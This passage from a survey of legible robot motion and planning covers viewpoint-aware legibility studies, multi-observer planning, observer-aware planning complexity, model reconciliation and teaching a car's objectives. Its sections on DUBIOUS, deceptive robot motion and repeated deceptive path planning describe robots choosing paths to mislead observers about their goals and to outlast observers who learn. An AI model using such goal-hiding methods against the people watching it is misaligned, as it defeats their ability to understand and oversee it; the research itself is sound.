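The rest of the 2013 method stays the same. In the side-view example, the program raises the hand instead of swinging it to the right. The raised path has the same real cost as the swing, but it would be less legible to someone who could see everything.

To test the method, people on Mechanical Turk watched a 22-second video of a dot moving toward one of two goals, seen almost from table level. The video stopped at 6, 12 and 18 seconds, and each time they named the goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Wrong answers scored zero and early answers counted most. In 196 usable responses, the path planned for the side view scored higher than the one planned for an all-seeing observer (p = .040). Both scores dropped at the last stop, when the dot was coming down. Several people wrote that it "appeared to be changing goals". They had read the rise as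 movement toward the far goal, so the descent looked like a return to the near one.

The result for a simulated seven-joint arm is more worrying. Across a side view and a three-quarter view, with 278 responses in all, planning for the viewpoint raised the average success rate from 20% to 44%, but guessing at random between the two bottles would give about 50%. The arm that ignored the viewpoint therefore seems to have led most people to choose the wrong bottle, and planning for the viewpoint only stopped it from misleading them. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that the arm's motion may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest adding head and torso movements.

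The projection probably exaggerates how much a side view hides. The participants had only a flat video, but people in a room judge depth with two eyes and from the objects around the robot.

### When the robot is out of sight

Objects can also hide the robot for part of its path. While it is hidden, the observer still knows where it disappeared and how long ago. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore have the modelled observer consider all the places x where the robot might be by now, giving more weight to those that an efficient robot would probably have reached:

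P(G | hidden at time t) ∝ exp(V_G(S)) × [weighted average of exp(−V_G(x)) over possible places x] × P(G)

The observer's belief in the robot's goal can keep rising while the robot is hidden, because an observer who last saw it heading right will imagine it farther to the right as time passes. The robot's actual movements behind the obstacle do not affect this belief, so the optimizer does not push hidden waypoints toward exaggeration and keeps that stretch nearly straight. The trajectory cost saved there allows more exaggeration where the observer can see.

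Once the robot reappears, the modelled belief depends only on its present position, as if it had never been hidden. An experiment with 94 usable responses supports this. A dot passed behind a grey area with a small window in it. The planner that accounted for the area sent the dot past the window, while the ordinary planner sent it on a wider path that missed the window. The first path was more legible (p = .010), and the two groups differed mainly at the middle stop. By the last stop, when both dots were back in view, the groups did about equally well. The window made this an easy test for the first planner, since only its group saw the dot halfway through.

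In a large room the robot may be out of view for most of its journey. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022), in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, studied a robot waiter approaching one of two restaurant tables. They weight each moment by how near the robot is to the centre of the customer's gaze, from 1 at the centre, falling steadily to 0 at 60 degrees to either side. This replaces the 2013 score's emphasis on early moments, which does little good if the customer is facing the other way. *Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) uses a yes-or-no version, which ignores any part of the path outside the field of view, and adds a penalty for leaving it.

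Taylor and colleagues showed 300 people first-person videos from five seats around one of the tables. Viewers moved a slider to show which table they thought the robot was heading for. From the seat with the worst view, they could see the robot 25% of the time when it took the ordinary legible path to their table, and 43% of the time when it took the path planned for that seat. People in seats with poor views were right about the goal for a longer final stretch when the robot used the path planned for them. People with good views showed no clear benefit. In one seat, the planned path let people see all of the robot's approach instead of 41%, but this had no reliable benefit, perhaps because they could already see the beginning of the ordinary path.

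The tailored paths also confused people more often. When the robot approached their own table, people viewing from the two worst seats became uncertain again 0.59 and 0.81 times per video on average, compared with 0.34 and 0.38 for the ordinary path. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to a sharp turn that made the robot look as if it would go past. Their observer model, like the 2013 one, infers the goal from progress toward each table. But when asked how they had decided, 158 participants mentioned the robot's direction of movement and 92 its eyes or where it was looking, while only 63 mentioned its distance from the tables. Accounting for what the observer can see does not help much if the model is wrong about which cues the observer uses.

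### Inattention as a flatter belief

People can have the robot in full view and still miss what it is doing. Goyal and colleagues represent this with the rationality parameter:

P(G | movement) ∝ exp(−C(movement, G) / λ)

λ multiplies the cost in Dragan's version but divides it here, so a high λ now means that the observer draws weak conclusions. As λ grows, differences in cost between goals matter less, and the observer's belief approaches equal probability for every goal. As λ approaches zero, the observer becomes certain of the goal with the lowest cost.

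In the worked example seen from above, raising λ from 1 to 4 lowers the belief after the slight bend from 0.70 to 0.55, and after the wide swing from 0.84 to 0.60. The wide swing still produces the higher belief because λ does not change which position favours the true goal more, but the same detour now raises the belief less. With λ at 4, no position on the table could raise the belief above 0.62.

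Because λ weakens early and late evidence equally, it suits an observer who pays partial attention throughout better than one who is reading a phone. The phone reader may miss the first two seconds completely, then look up and see at once where the robot is going. Early exaggeration doesn't help this observer, but a clear position at the moment they look up helps a great deal. The visibility weights that Taylor and colleagues use would describe this observer better, if the robot knew when they were looking.

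In the master's thesis *Toward Enabling Safe & Efficient Human-Robot Manipulation in Shared Workspaces*, Hayne (2016) used a head-mounted eye tracker and a motion-capture system to try to detect whether a person was looking at the robot arm. The arm starts on an ordinary path. If the person's line of gaze meets the arm, it switches to a path that moves toward its goal and away from the other goals. Hayne argues that the robot should otherwise save the effort of switching. The system ran, but Hayne did not test whether people understood it. In simulation, the supposedly legible path raised the robot's shoulder abnormally high, and Hayne doubted that it would make the goal clearer.

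### Distracted walkers in the hallway

Goyal and colleagues expected legible motion to be more valuable when pedestrians are distracted. They reasoned that an attentive pedestrian and the robot may share the work of avoiding each other, but a distracted pedestrian finds this harder, so even a subtle signal should help. Their second 2026 study tested this with 45 new participants in the same hallway. Participants listened to a passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone while walking back and forth with their stickers. Each person encountered three of the earlier controllers: Social Momentum, the adaptive-side controller and the one with no signalling. The researchers reused data from the first study for the undistracted comparison.

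The listening task distracted participants, who rated the mental demand at 8.58 on a 21-point scale with the task and 4.14 without it, and walked at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11. The task was still manageable, since 91% of participants had perfect scores.

Conflict-resolution time averaged 2.35 seconds with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive-side controller and 0.81 seconds with no signalling. A longer time means an earlier resolution, and all the differences were significant (p < .01). People also changed speed less abruptly around Social Momentum than around the robot that did not signal (p < .05). But their ratings of competence, discomfort and everything else on the questionnaires did not differ significantly between controllers. Distracted people generally gave more uniform ratings, and may have been satisfied with any robot that did not hit them.

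The hypothesis failed, as statistical tests found no sign that distraction changed how the controllers compared. Social Momentum's lead over no signalling in conflict-resolution time was 1.54 seconds among distracted walkers and had been 1.35 seconds among attentive ones, a small difference between two separate groups of people. An exploratory analysis suggested that Social Momentum's advantage in smoothness grew with walking speed, but the overall test for such an effect was not significant.

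Goyal and colleagues take the results as evidence that legible motion still helps when people are distracted, perhaps because they notice movement at the edge of their vision without consciously working out what it means. This is possible, but as in the first study, the timing may reflect the robot's giving way as much as its signalling. If so, the benefit should persist under distraction, because people don't need to look up to benefit from a robot that is out of their way. Distracted people still did at least three-quarters of the avoiding with every controller, so they were evidently not oblivious to the robot.

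As far as the paper shows, the robots' controllers did not account for distraction. Goyal and colleagues describe no change to the controllers for the second study, list no value for λ among their settings, and leave adapting λ to future work. Social Momentum rewards angular momentum instead of a calculated belief, so its reward has no λ to adjust. The experiment therefore tested whether signals meant for an attentive pedestrian still work on a distracted one. Whether a robot does better when its observer model includes the distraction remains untested. The robot also moved slowly, so people may have been able to ignore it more safely than a faster one.

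### Several observers at once

In the restaurant, viewers often understood the robot less well when it used a path planned for somebody else at the table. The effect depended on more than how far apart the two people sat. When two neighbours sat equally far from the person the robot was addressing, the one on the right consistently understood the robot better, probably because that seat had a better view of its approach.

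Taylor and colleagues see no obvious way to combine the observers' views. If the planner adds up everyone's scores, it may neglect the people with the poorest views, who contribute little to the total. If it prioritizes the most restricted view, it may make the path worse for everyone else. For hallways, Bastarache and colleagues maximize the lowest score, which is closer to the second approach.

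*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses a weighted sum, and adds observers from whom the robot wants to hide its goal. Each observer has a region of the floor they can see and a motive between −1 and 1. The planner looks for the path with the highest total of

motive × legibility, for each friendly observer

|motive| × (1 − legibility), for each hostile observer

and calculates each person's legibility only from the stretch that person can see. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues call their program DUBIOUS. It starts with a straight path, tries 100 random variations at a time and shifts toward the better ones, repeating this 1,000 times. For a hostile observer, the designer chooses one of two strategies. The robot can try to raise that observer's belief in a decoy goal, or it can treat the observer's region as costly and stay out of it.

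In the first simulation, wrongly assuming that the observer could see the whole floor made the robot's path score worse than a straight line. The single friendly observer could see only part of the floor. The path optimized for an all-seeing observer curved away from the other goals, and therefore away from the actual observer. It scored 0.333, compared with 0.440 for a straight line. DUBIOUS scored 0.452, barely better than the straight line, because the parts of the floor this observer could see lay toward the wrong goals.

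With a friendly and a hostile observer who could see partly overlapping regions, the straight path scored 0.438 for both. Avoiding the hostile observer's region raised the friendly observer's score to 0.540 and cut the hostile observer's to zero, because the hostile observer saw nothing. The decoy strategy scored 0.539 for the friendly observer and 0.294 for the hostile one.

This separation requires a place that only the friend can see. In another scene, the friendly observer's region lay wholly inside the hostile one's. The friend had a motive of 1 and the hostile observer only −0.25, but the decoy strategy lowered both scores by about the same amount, from 0.431 to 0.390 for the friend and from 0.442 to 0.400 for the hostile observer. The straight path was better by the planner's own objective, with a total of 0.57 against 0.54. DUBIOUS did not choose it because the program rewards belief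 in the decoy instead of maximizing that total directly.

Two people who see the same movement and reason the same way will reach the same conclusion, so a robot cannot inform one and mislead the other by its path alone. It could do so only if they differed in some other way, such as in what they already know. A similar problem arises in planning tasks made of separate steps when observers see only some of the results of each step.

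The simulated observers also follow the 2013 formula exactly and stay still, and the robot knows their regions and motives. Even so, more optimization made the paths increasingly extreme, as it did for Dragan and Srinivasa before they added the trust region.

### Making the goal unclear on purpose

A robot needs the same observer model to hide its goal as to reveal it. In *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015), the robot calculates what the observer will infer, then chooses the path that keeps the observer's belief in its true goal as low as possible. In the worked example, moving the hand through (−1, 2) on its way to the right-hand object lowers the observer's belief in that goal to 0.30 at the halfway point.

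When the researchers asked six untrained people to draw deceptive paths for a dot, 67% of the drawings exaggerated toward the wrong goal. Others switched back and forth or stayed ambiguous for as long as possible. Changing what the model maximizes produces all three kinds of path, and the model predicts that exaggeration will deceive best. An experiment with 313 people confirmed this, but the ambiguous path deceived people more than predicted. It ran straight up the middle, which left the modelled observer undecided, yet a surprising number of viewers were very confident that the dot was "clearly" going to one side, and some of them were wrong.

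Some people also took deceptive motion to be unintentional. Twelve participants played a game in which they had to grab the bottle that a real robot was reaching for. After the robot tricked them, seven thought it had done so deliberately and five did not. Three of the five thought the arm had to move that way, for example to stretch out. Trust in the robot fell overall (p < .01), but with so few players the size of the drop is uncertain.

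The model's most serious error is that its observer never learns. In a further experiment, 51 people watched the dot deceive them six times and saw the true goal after each guess. Exaggeration fooled everybody in the first round, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, exaggeration had lost much of its effect and the ambiguous path deceived significantly more people (p < .01). When there are only two goals, a robot that always feints toward the wrong one reveals its true goal to anyone who has noticed the habit. Dragan and colleagues treated the encounter as a game in which the observer decides whether to trust the robot. From this they derived the best strategy over all six rounds, which was to deceive in the first and then choose at random between deceptive and legible motion.

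Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulated the same failure over 400 rounds. Their observer is a neural network that sees roughly the first half of each path, guesses which of five goals the agent is heading for, and then trains on the whole path and the right answer. A planner designed for a fixed observer worked well at first, because the network had seen only honest paths, but the network soon learned its routes. A planner that adjusted after every round also fell behind, because it was always responding to the previous round's observer. Cao and colleagues did better by training the planner to anticipate how the observer would change, though this made the paths slightly longer. Their planner receives the observer's exact beliefs after each round, which a real opponent is unlikely to provide. When they added pirates that chased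 the agent toward whichever goal the observer thought most likely, the pirates caught it more often as the rounds went on, whichever planner it used.

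## Legible plans in tasks made of separate steps

A robot arm can bend its path to show which object it is reaching for. When a job takes several actions, such as building a tower of blocks or loading a ship, the robot can also show its goal by choosing which action to take first.

Planners often model a task made of separate steps as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the reward for taking that action. A policy is a rule that selects an action in every state, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

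In an ordinary Markov decision process, the robot gets no reward for being understood, because the reward depends only on the world and the robot's actions. To change this, a designer can add the observer's belief to the state. In a block-building task, the state would then include both where the blocks are and what the observer thinks the robot is building. Alternatively, the designer can make the reward depend on what an observer would believe after seeing the robot's actions so far.

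### A wasted move that counts against a rival goal

*A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) gives an example with lettered blocks. In a simplified version, A, R and M stand on a table and S sits on top of M. The robot moves one block at a time and wants to build a tower that spells ARMS from top to bottom. The observer thinks the robot is equally likely to be building RAMS. Either tower takes four moves, and in both cases the first two moves put S on the table and then M on top of S.

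Suppose the robot puts R on A first. This wastes one move if it is building ARMS, which now takes five. It wastes two if it is building RAMS, because it would have to take R off, put A on M and then put R back. The table applies the progress formula for continuous paths, counting each move as 1.

| Moves made | Direct plan | Belief in ARMS | Signalling plan | Belief in ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
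| 1 | S to the table | 0.50 | R onto A | 0.73 |
| 2 | M onto S | 0.50 | S to the table | 0.73 |
| 3 | R onto M | 0.88 | M onto S | 0.73 |
| 4 | A onto R | 0.98 | R onto M | 0.88 |
| 5 | (finished) | | A onto R | 0.98 |

The signal helps only during the first two moves. After the third, an observer is surer of the goal if the robot follows the direct plan, and the robot is also closer to finishing. The extra move is therefore worthwhile only if the observer has to act early, based on a fairly confident guess.

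### Planning with the observer's belief

*Action Selection for Transparent Planning* (MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2018) adds the observer's belief to the state. Its planner prefers sequences of actions that keep the belief, on average, close to certainty in the true goal. It stops when the true goal's probability exceeds that of every other goal by at least one divided by the number of goals. With two goals, the belief in the true goal must reach 0.75. The signalling plan for ARMS falls just short of this on its first move and reaches it one move later than the direct plan does. If the observer gave each move twice the weight, the signalling plan's first move, R on A, would raise the belief to 0.88 and meet the threshold immediately.

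This objective does not require the robot to finish its job. In one example, the robot wants to spell BASH, and the observer thinks it may be spelling HABS. The robot builds ASH on top of B, which makes its goal clear but leaves B at the wrong end of the tower. If the observer is still unconvinced, the robot can lift A off and put it back. MacNally and colleagues compare this to an adult who wants to put something in a closed cupboard and keeps bumping into it to show a toddler that goal. They suggest that the robot switch to an ordinary planner once the observer has understood.

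In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019), the observer receives partial information about each action and rules out only what is impossible, without expecting the plan to be efficient. A plan is legible if, once it is over, the observer's information fits at most a chosen number of goals. Suppose a port has to load a sensitive crate onto a ship and also take in new cargo, and an informant reports each event to the observer without identifying the crates. The observer can work out from the known stock which crate went aboard if the port loads it first, but not if the new cargo arrives first. Both orders are equally efficient, so the port loses no efficiency by choosing the legible one.

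For this observer, putting R on A would reveal nothing, since the robot could still build RAMS. The definition also leaves out how early the observer learns the goal. In Kulkarni and colleagues' tests on three standard planning problems, legible plans were 15% to 29% longer than the best ordinary ones. Finding a legible plan took three to four minutes on average, compared with less than ten seconds for an ordinary plan. These averages exclude 25 of the 150 test cases, in which the legible planner or its goal-hiding counterpart ran out of time.

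Miura and Zilberstein make the reward depend on the observer's belief about the robot's goal and call the result an observer-aware Markov decision process. The observer remembers what the robot has done, so the reward for an arrangement of blocks can depend on the moves that led to it. The planner therefore has to consider the history as well as the current arrangement when it chooses an action, and the number of possible histories multiplies with every move.

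They proved that planning for a Bayesian observer over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It remains NP-hard even if every action has only one possible outcome and the robot's choice depends only on the current state. No known algorithm is always fast for either version. Kulkarni and colleagues proved their own version EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory it needs can grow exponentially. Their planner must track every state that the observer considers possible.

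These results describe the worst case. Miura and Zilberstein's exact method could not solve some maze and driving problems within an hour and two gigabytes of memory. An approximate method that samples possible futures improved on the ordinary plan in every problem but one, where the ordinary plan was already the best. It gave no guarantee of how good its answer was after a limited search. Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024) set out to provide one in *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*.

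The framework in *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) avoids histories by scoring each action on its own, so its modelled observer has no memory. After putting R on A, the robot moves S to the table, which it would have to do for either tower. The observer's belief in ARMS then falls back toward 0.5, although a person would probably remember the first move.

### Choosing among ordinary plans

Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, do without a special planner. They describe the job in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and have an existing program generate up to 200 different plans that reach the goal. A second program estimates what the observer would believe after each step and picks the plan with the highest

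average legibility − γ × plan length

where γ is a penalty that the designer chooses.

Without a penalty, the chosen plans scored 1.54 times as high on legibility as the most efficient plans, averaged over nine kinds of problem, and were 2.09 times as long. In block stacking they were about six times as long, because the robot could repeat moves to strengthen the signal. With the penalty γ set to 0.01, the plans averaged 1.16 times the legibility and 1.36 times the length of the most efficient ones. At 0.1, the program almost always chose the efficient plan. No single penalty is likely to suit every job, since legibility did not improve in one kind of problem when the observer had full information.

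Their observer judges each goal by dividing the cost of the best plan for that goal by the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions. The observed actions must occur in the right order, but unseen actions may come before or between them. This changes how the observer interprets R on A. The efficient plan for RAMS ends with that move, so the ratio for RAMS is 1, while the ratio for ARMS is four-fifths. Someone reading an incomplete log of the robot's moves would therefore lean toward RAMS, while someone who watched from the start would lean toward ARMS.

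### Plans that fit expectations and plans that reveal the rest

Besides legibility, planning researchers study explicability and plan predictability, which can matter to people who know the goal already.

A plan is explicable if it fits what the observer believes the robot would do. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, measure this by how far the plan is from the nearest plan the observer expects, for example in cost. Someone who knows that the robot is building ARMS expects the direct plan, and the signalling plan is one move too long. If the observer expects a plan the robot can't carry out, the robot has to look for one close to it that it can.

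Miura and Zilberstein measure explicability by how little the observer suspects the robot of acting at random. This suspicion works like the "neither goal" explanation for strange reaches. If it again has a weight of 0.1, putting R on A raises the belief in ARMS to 0.61 instead of 0.73 and the belief that the goal is neither tower from 0.05 to 0.17, so the move is legible but somewhat inexplicable. When Miura and Zilberstein rewarded both properties in a maze, the robot made a smaller detour than it did for legibility alone.

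A plan is called predictable if its first actions reveal the rest to someone who knows the goal. Suppose a robot starts at the middle of three shelves, which stand in a row one metre apart, and has to collect a book from each. If it takes the middle book first, it can then go left and then right, or right and then left, and it travels three metres either way. If it leaves the middle book and takes the left one first, it still travels three metres, but the only short way to finish is to take the middle book and then the right one. All these plans are explicable, and the one that starts on the left is the most predictable once the robot has taken its first book.

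*Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) defines a plan's predictability as the probability of the remaining actions, given the goal and the first few actions. The best plan depends on how many actions the observer will see before having to predict the rest, and its first actions can look irrational. When actions can fail, there may be no fixed sequence to predict. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) therefore has the modelled observer guess only the next action or state, and penalizes the robot by the probability that the guess is wrong. The framework also covers observers with a partial view and goals that change during the task.

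### Wrong beliefs about what the robot can do

The planners of Kulkarni and colleagues and of Miura and Zilberstein assume that the robot knows how the observer models it. Kulkarni and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the robot's actions and their effects. Sreedharan and colleagues think people's expectations are harder to guess for tasks than for motion, where a planner can reasonably assume that people expect straight lines. The interviews about HERB suggest that even this assumption is optimistic for a robot arm. According to *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), people misread a robot's plans more often when they are not experts and the robot's physical abilities differ greatly from their own.

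Suppose R has a sloping top, and the person wrongly believes that the robot can't balance A on it. The last move in building ARMS is to put A on R, so the person rules out ARMS before the robot starts. When the robot puts R on A, it predicts that the person will give ARMS a probability of 0.73. The person still gives it zero, and the two blocks now read RA, like the top of RAMS. The robot made this extra move to signal ARMS, but the move fits the person's mistaken belief that ARMS is impossible.

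The robot could demonstrate the ability instead. In another of Miura and Zilberstein's examples, the observer doubts that the robot can handle an oddly shaped block, so the robot picks the block up and puts it down before starting work. Here it would have to put A on R. But that is a poor start on ARMS, because the robot must take A off again before putting R on M. A person who now accepts that both towers are possible would think the robot is more likely to be building RAMS, with a belief of only 0.27 in ARMS.

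A person who overestimates the robot's abilities can also misread its goal. If the person thinks it can carry two blocks at once, putting R on A looks like an efficient start on RAMS, since the robot could later lift the pair onto M. The person's belief that the goal is ARMS again falls to 0.27.

MacNally and colleagues' experiments show that a planner can do worse when its assumption about the observer's reasoning is wrong. Their transparent planner assumed an observer who compares the costs of plans. With a simulated observer of that kind, it needed 44% to 85% as many actions as an ordinary planner to make the goal clear, depending on the type of problem. They then substituted an observer who counts landmarks, the steps that every plan for a goal must include. The two planners did about equally well in five of the nine types of problem, but in the other four the transparent planner needed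 34% to 92% more actions. The comparison is slightly unfair to the transparent planner, because the ordinary planner looks for landmarks, as this observer does. Still, the result contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that the method is robust to assumptions about the observer.

Persiani and Hellström give the observer a separate model of the robot. In their example, a commander follows a rescue robot on a map that lacks the obstacles the robot has detected. The robot judges legibility on the commander's map and cost on its own, and crosses some difficult ground to keep its route legible to the commander. But they assume that every plan the robot can make also exists in the observer's model. This assumption fails for someone who thinks A can't go on R, because that person's model contains no plan for ARMS. The experiments cover only observers who lack information, and the planner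 always knows what kind of information is missing.

The observers in all these planning experiments were programs. Miura and Zilberstein based their observer's reasoning on Baker and colleagues' maze study, so it has some support from human data. MacNally and colleagues, Miura and Zilberstein, and Persiani and Hellström leave testing their own plans on people to future work.

### Explaining the difference

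A robot that knows about the person's mistake can correct it in words. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this model reconciliation. The robot compares its own model of the task with the model it thinks the person has, then suggests changes to the person's model that would make the robot's plan the best one in it. For the blocks, it only has to tell the person that A can stand on R.

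*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes the original method as a search through the models between the person's and the robot's. The search stops at a model in which the robot's plan is the best, and the explanation consists of the changes to the person's model needed to reach it. If the person also wrongly thought that M could not stand on R, a minimal explanation would not correct this, because the plan does not place M on R. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) states the aim in terms of cost. In the person's model, the robot's plan costs more than the plan the person expects, and the explanation should shrink this gap, ideally to zero.

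This kind of explanation shows why a plan makes sense for a given goal, but it need not reveal the goal. Once the person accepts that A can stand on R, both towers are possible again, and the robot still has to signal which one it is building or name it. Naming it would save the extra move. MacNally and colleagues point out that speech has drawbacks too, for instance when one person supervises a team of robots that all announce their intentions aloud. Sreedharan and colleagues describe planners that trade off explaining a plan against acting as the person expects. In Miura and Zilberstein's *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (2024), the robot plans its actions and messages together.

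The original method assumed that the robot knew the person's model, which it rarely does. In *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024), the robot has only an approximation. One way to represent the uncertainty, described by Sreedharan and colleagues, is to list the facts about the robot's actions that the person may or may not believe. Ten such facts give 1,024 possible models. An explanation that covers all of them is safe but may tell people much they already know. The robot can also learn a simpler substitute for the person's model from data, or assume a typical person.

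Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, have the robot wait for a question, so it needs no model of the person in advance. Their robot is an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why it can't do something, a language model picks out the action and the object, then makes a series of checks:

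- whether the robot knows this kind of object at all
- whether it can in fact perform the action now
- whether it currently detects the object
- whether an unmet condition blocks the action, such as a closed microwave door

If none of these checks explains the problem, the robot replies that it has not been trained to perform the action.

The second check catches the kind of mistake the person made about A and R. If a user asks why the robot can't do something that it can do, the robot tells them it can. Besch and colleagues also allow for errors in the robot's model, which many reconciliation methods assume is correct. For example, if the user replies that the microwave is open, the robot can correct its record. They ran the system on the real wheelchair robot and on a digital copy.

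*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) followed up the 2017 proposal with two studies of human participants. In the first, 22 participants explained a plan to a teammate whose map differed from theirs, to test whether people would naturally do so by correcting the teammate's map. This can test whether such explanations resemble human ones, but not whether they help anyone infer a robot's goal.

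Waiting for the user to ask a question works when something has visibly gone wrong and the user wants to know why. But the person watching the blocks is sure that the robot is building RAMS, and the first move seems to fit, so they have no reason to ask whether block A can stand on block R.

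## Showing people what a robot values

A person can know a robot's goal and still misjudge how it will get there. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held et al., 2017) describes a passenger whose self-driving car has to change lanes before a right turn. The car brakes suddenly and merges behind another vehicle because it gives safety much more weight than speed. A passenger who knew this would expect the braking, but one who didn't might be frightened.

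A robot that moves legibly assumes that the observer knows the cost it minimizes and has to infer its goal. A passenger in a self-driving car already knows the goal but has to work out the cost, for instance how much delay the car will accept to stay clear of other traffic. The car can help by choosing the situations in which people see it, while driving as it normally would, without exaggeration. But people learn little from many situations. On an empty highway, a cautious car and an aggressive one both stay in their lane at the speed limit. The passenger learns much more when the car speeds up to cut in front of another.

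Watching the robot may not be enough, since the people who watched HERB got no better at predicting its reaches to new bottle positions. Huang and colleagues wanted to use a few well-chosen examples to prepare people for situations they had not seen.

### Inferring an objective from examples

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts behaviour cloning, which copies demonstrated actions, with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards behind them. A learner that has inferred the rewards can also plan in new situations, but the demonstrations don't determine a unique reward function, because several can lead to the same behaviour.

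Huang and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning as the observer model, so here the person does the inferring. The car's reward for a path is a weighted sum of features: closeness to the other vehicle, acceleration, change from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. The modelled observer knows the features but not the weights, which are written together as θ. After each example, the observer updates their belief by Bayes' rule:

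P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(path 1 | θ) × P(path 2 | θ) × …

The program looks for the situations that would give the observer the strongest belief in the car's true weights. It adds one at a time, always the one that raises this belief most, and stops after ten or when another would not help. People only need to understand the car's priorities well enough to predict what it will do, even if they can't state the weights. The modelled observer assumes the examples are ordinary driving, although someone who knew that the car had picked them to teach might infer more from each one.

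### Exact and approximate observers

To use this formula, the robot has to decide how probable a path seems to an observer who believes in a particular θ. An exact observer gives the path a probability of 1 if no other path would score higher under θ, and 0 otherwise. A single path that is slightly imperfect under θ therefore rules out that θ permanently.

Suppose a passenger thinks the car may be bold, moderate or cautious, and it is moderate. When there is plenty of room in the next lane, bold and moderate cars both merge ahead of the other vehicle, on paths that differ by 30 centimetres on average, while a cautious car drops behind. When there is less room, only a bold car merges ahead, and moderate and cautious cars drop behind on paths 40 centimetres apart. An exact observer can identify the moderate car from either situation alone because it detects even these small differences, but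 a real passenger may not notice them.

Huang and colleagues relax the exact model in two ways, both using the distance d between the path the car took and the path it would have taken under θ. Their deterministic observer keeps θ if d is no greater than a threshold τ and rules it out otherwise. Their probabilistic observer never rules anything out, but gives the path a probability under θ proportional to exp(−λd), which falls as d grows.

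With a threshold of one metre, the deterministic passenger needs both situations to tell that the car is moderate, because the first rules out a cautious car and the second rules out a bold one. If λ is 1 per metre, the probabilistic passenger believes after the first situation that the car is moderate with probability 0.57 and bold with probability 0.43. The second situation makes them almost certain that it is moderate.

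The distance d can itself mean different things:

- Reward distance is how much worse the car's path scores under θ than the best path would. An observer who uses it confuses paths with similar scores.
- Visual distance is the average gap between the two paths, moment by moment. An observer who uses it confuses paths that look alike.
- Strategy distance is zero if the two paths follow the same strategy, such as merging ahead, and infinite if they don't.

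The deterministic and probabilistic observers are identical with strategy distance, which leaves five approximate models. The probabilistic observer with reward distance has the same exponential form as Dragan and Srinivasa's observer for legible motion.

Huang and colleagues expected people to benefit from several examples, so for each model they chose the value of τ or λ that made the program show the largest number of different examples. They did not fit these values to people's answers. The approximate models therefore include a guess about how much teaching people need.

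### The right examples for the wrong observer

The researchers tried the models on a simulated three-lane highway with one other vehicle. They created 21,216 situations by varying that vehicle's position and speed, and whether the car had to merge right or drive on. In three kinds of situation, the car has a choice between two strategies. When merging, it can go ahead of the other vehicle or behind it; when the other vehicle is in front, it can stay behind or overtake; and when the other vehicle is tailgating, it can change lanes or speed up. In the remaining situations, the other vehicle does not get in the car's way.

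The program optimized a set of examples for each observer model. Huang and colleagues then calculated how strongly each simulated observer would believe in the true weights after seeing each set, and included a random set for comparison. As expected, each set worked best for the observer it was optimized for. The sets based on visual distance worked best with the other observers. This is useful for a robot that doesn't know how its audience reasons, although all the simulated observers came from the same small family of models.

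The exact observer learned equally well from every set, even the random one, because a handful of paths contains enough tiny differences to rule out all the wrong weights. The other observers learned very little from the random set. If people were exact observers, a robot would hardly need to choose its examples carefully.

### What people learned about the car

For the study with people, the researchers recruited 191 participants through Mechanical Turk and kept the 161 who could later name the car's two possible goals. Each participant saw the examples chosen for one of the six models (one exact, five approximate). In each of six new situations, participants then picked which of four paths best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was the confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong.

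The program had chosen only one example for the exact observer, because every other set of weights would have produced a slightly different path in that situation. Participants who saw that example did significantly worse than those who saw the examples for the best approximate model, which was deterministic and used visual distance (p = .025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. Of the three distances, visual distance did best and reward distance worst, but the difference between them was not significant (p = .07).

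The comparison is somewhat biased towards the approximate model, because Huang and colleagues picked the best of five after seeing the scores. The simplest correction would multiply the p-value by five, to about .125. They had predicted that some approximate model would help, but not which one. The winning model used visual distance, which had also held up best in the simulations, and this counts in its favour. The number of examples does not seem to explain the result, since it had almost no correlation with performance across the groups (r = 0.03).

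In a follow-up study, the researchers tested whether choosing examples helps at all. They showed eight randomly selected situations to a new group and kept the data from 28 people. The group that had seen the best model's examples scored higher than the new group, but not significantly (p = .23). People seem to have learned less from the single example for the exact observer than from the random set.

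### Seeing both strategies

Participants made one mistake that none of the models predicted. If they had seen the car merge ahead of another vehicle but never behind one, they tended to think it always merged ahead. In tests where the car would merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging. An observer weighing speed against safety would have realized that the same car might drop back when the gap was smaller.

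To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted the helpful examples for each test. They counted examples of the strategy being tested as positive or, if there were none, examples of the opposite strategy as negative. The count correlated strongly with people's scores (r = 0.83), although the researchers devised it after noticing the pattern in the same data.

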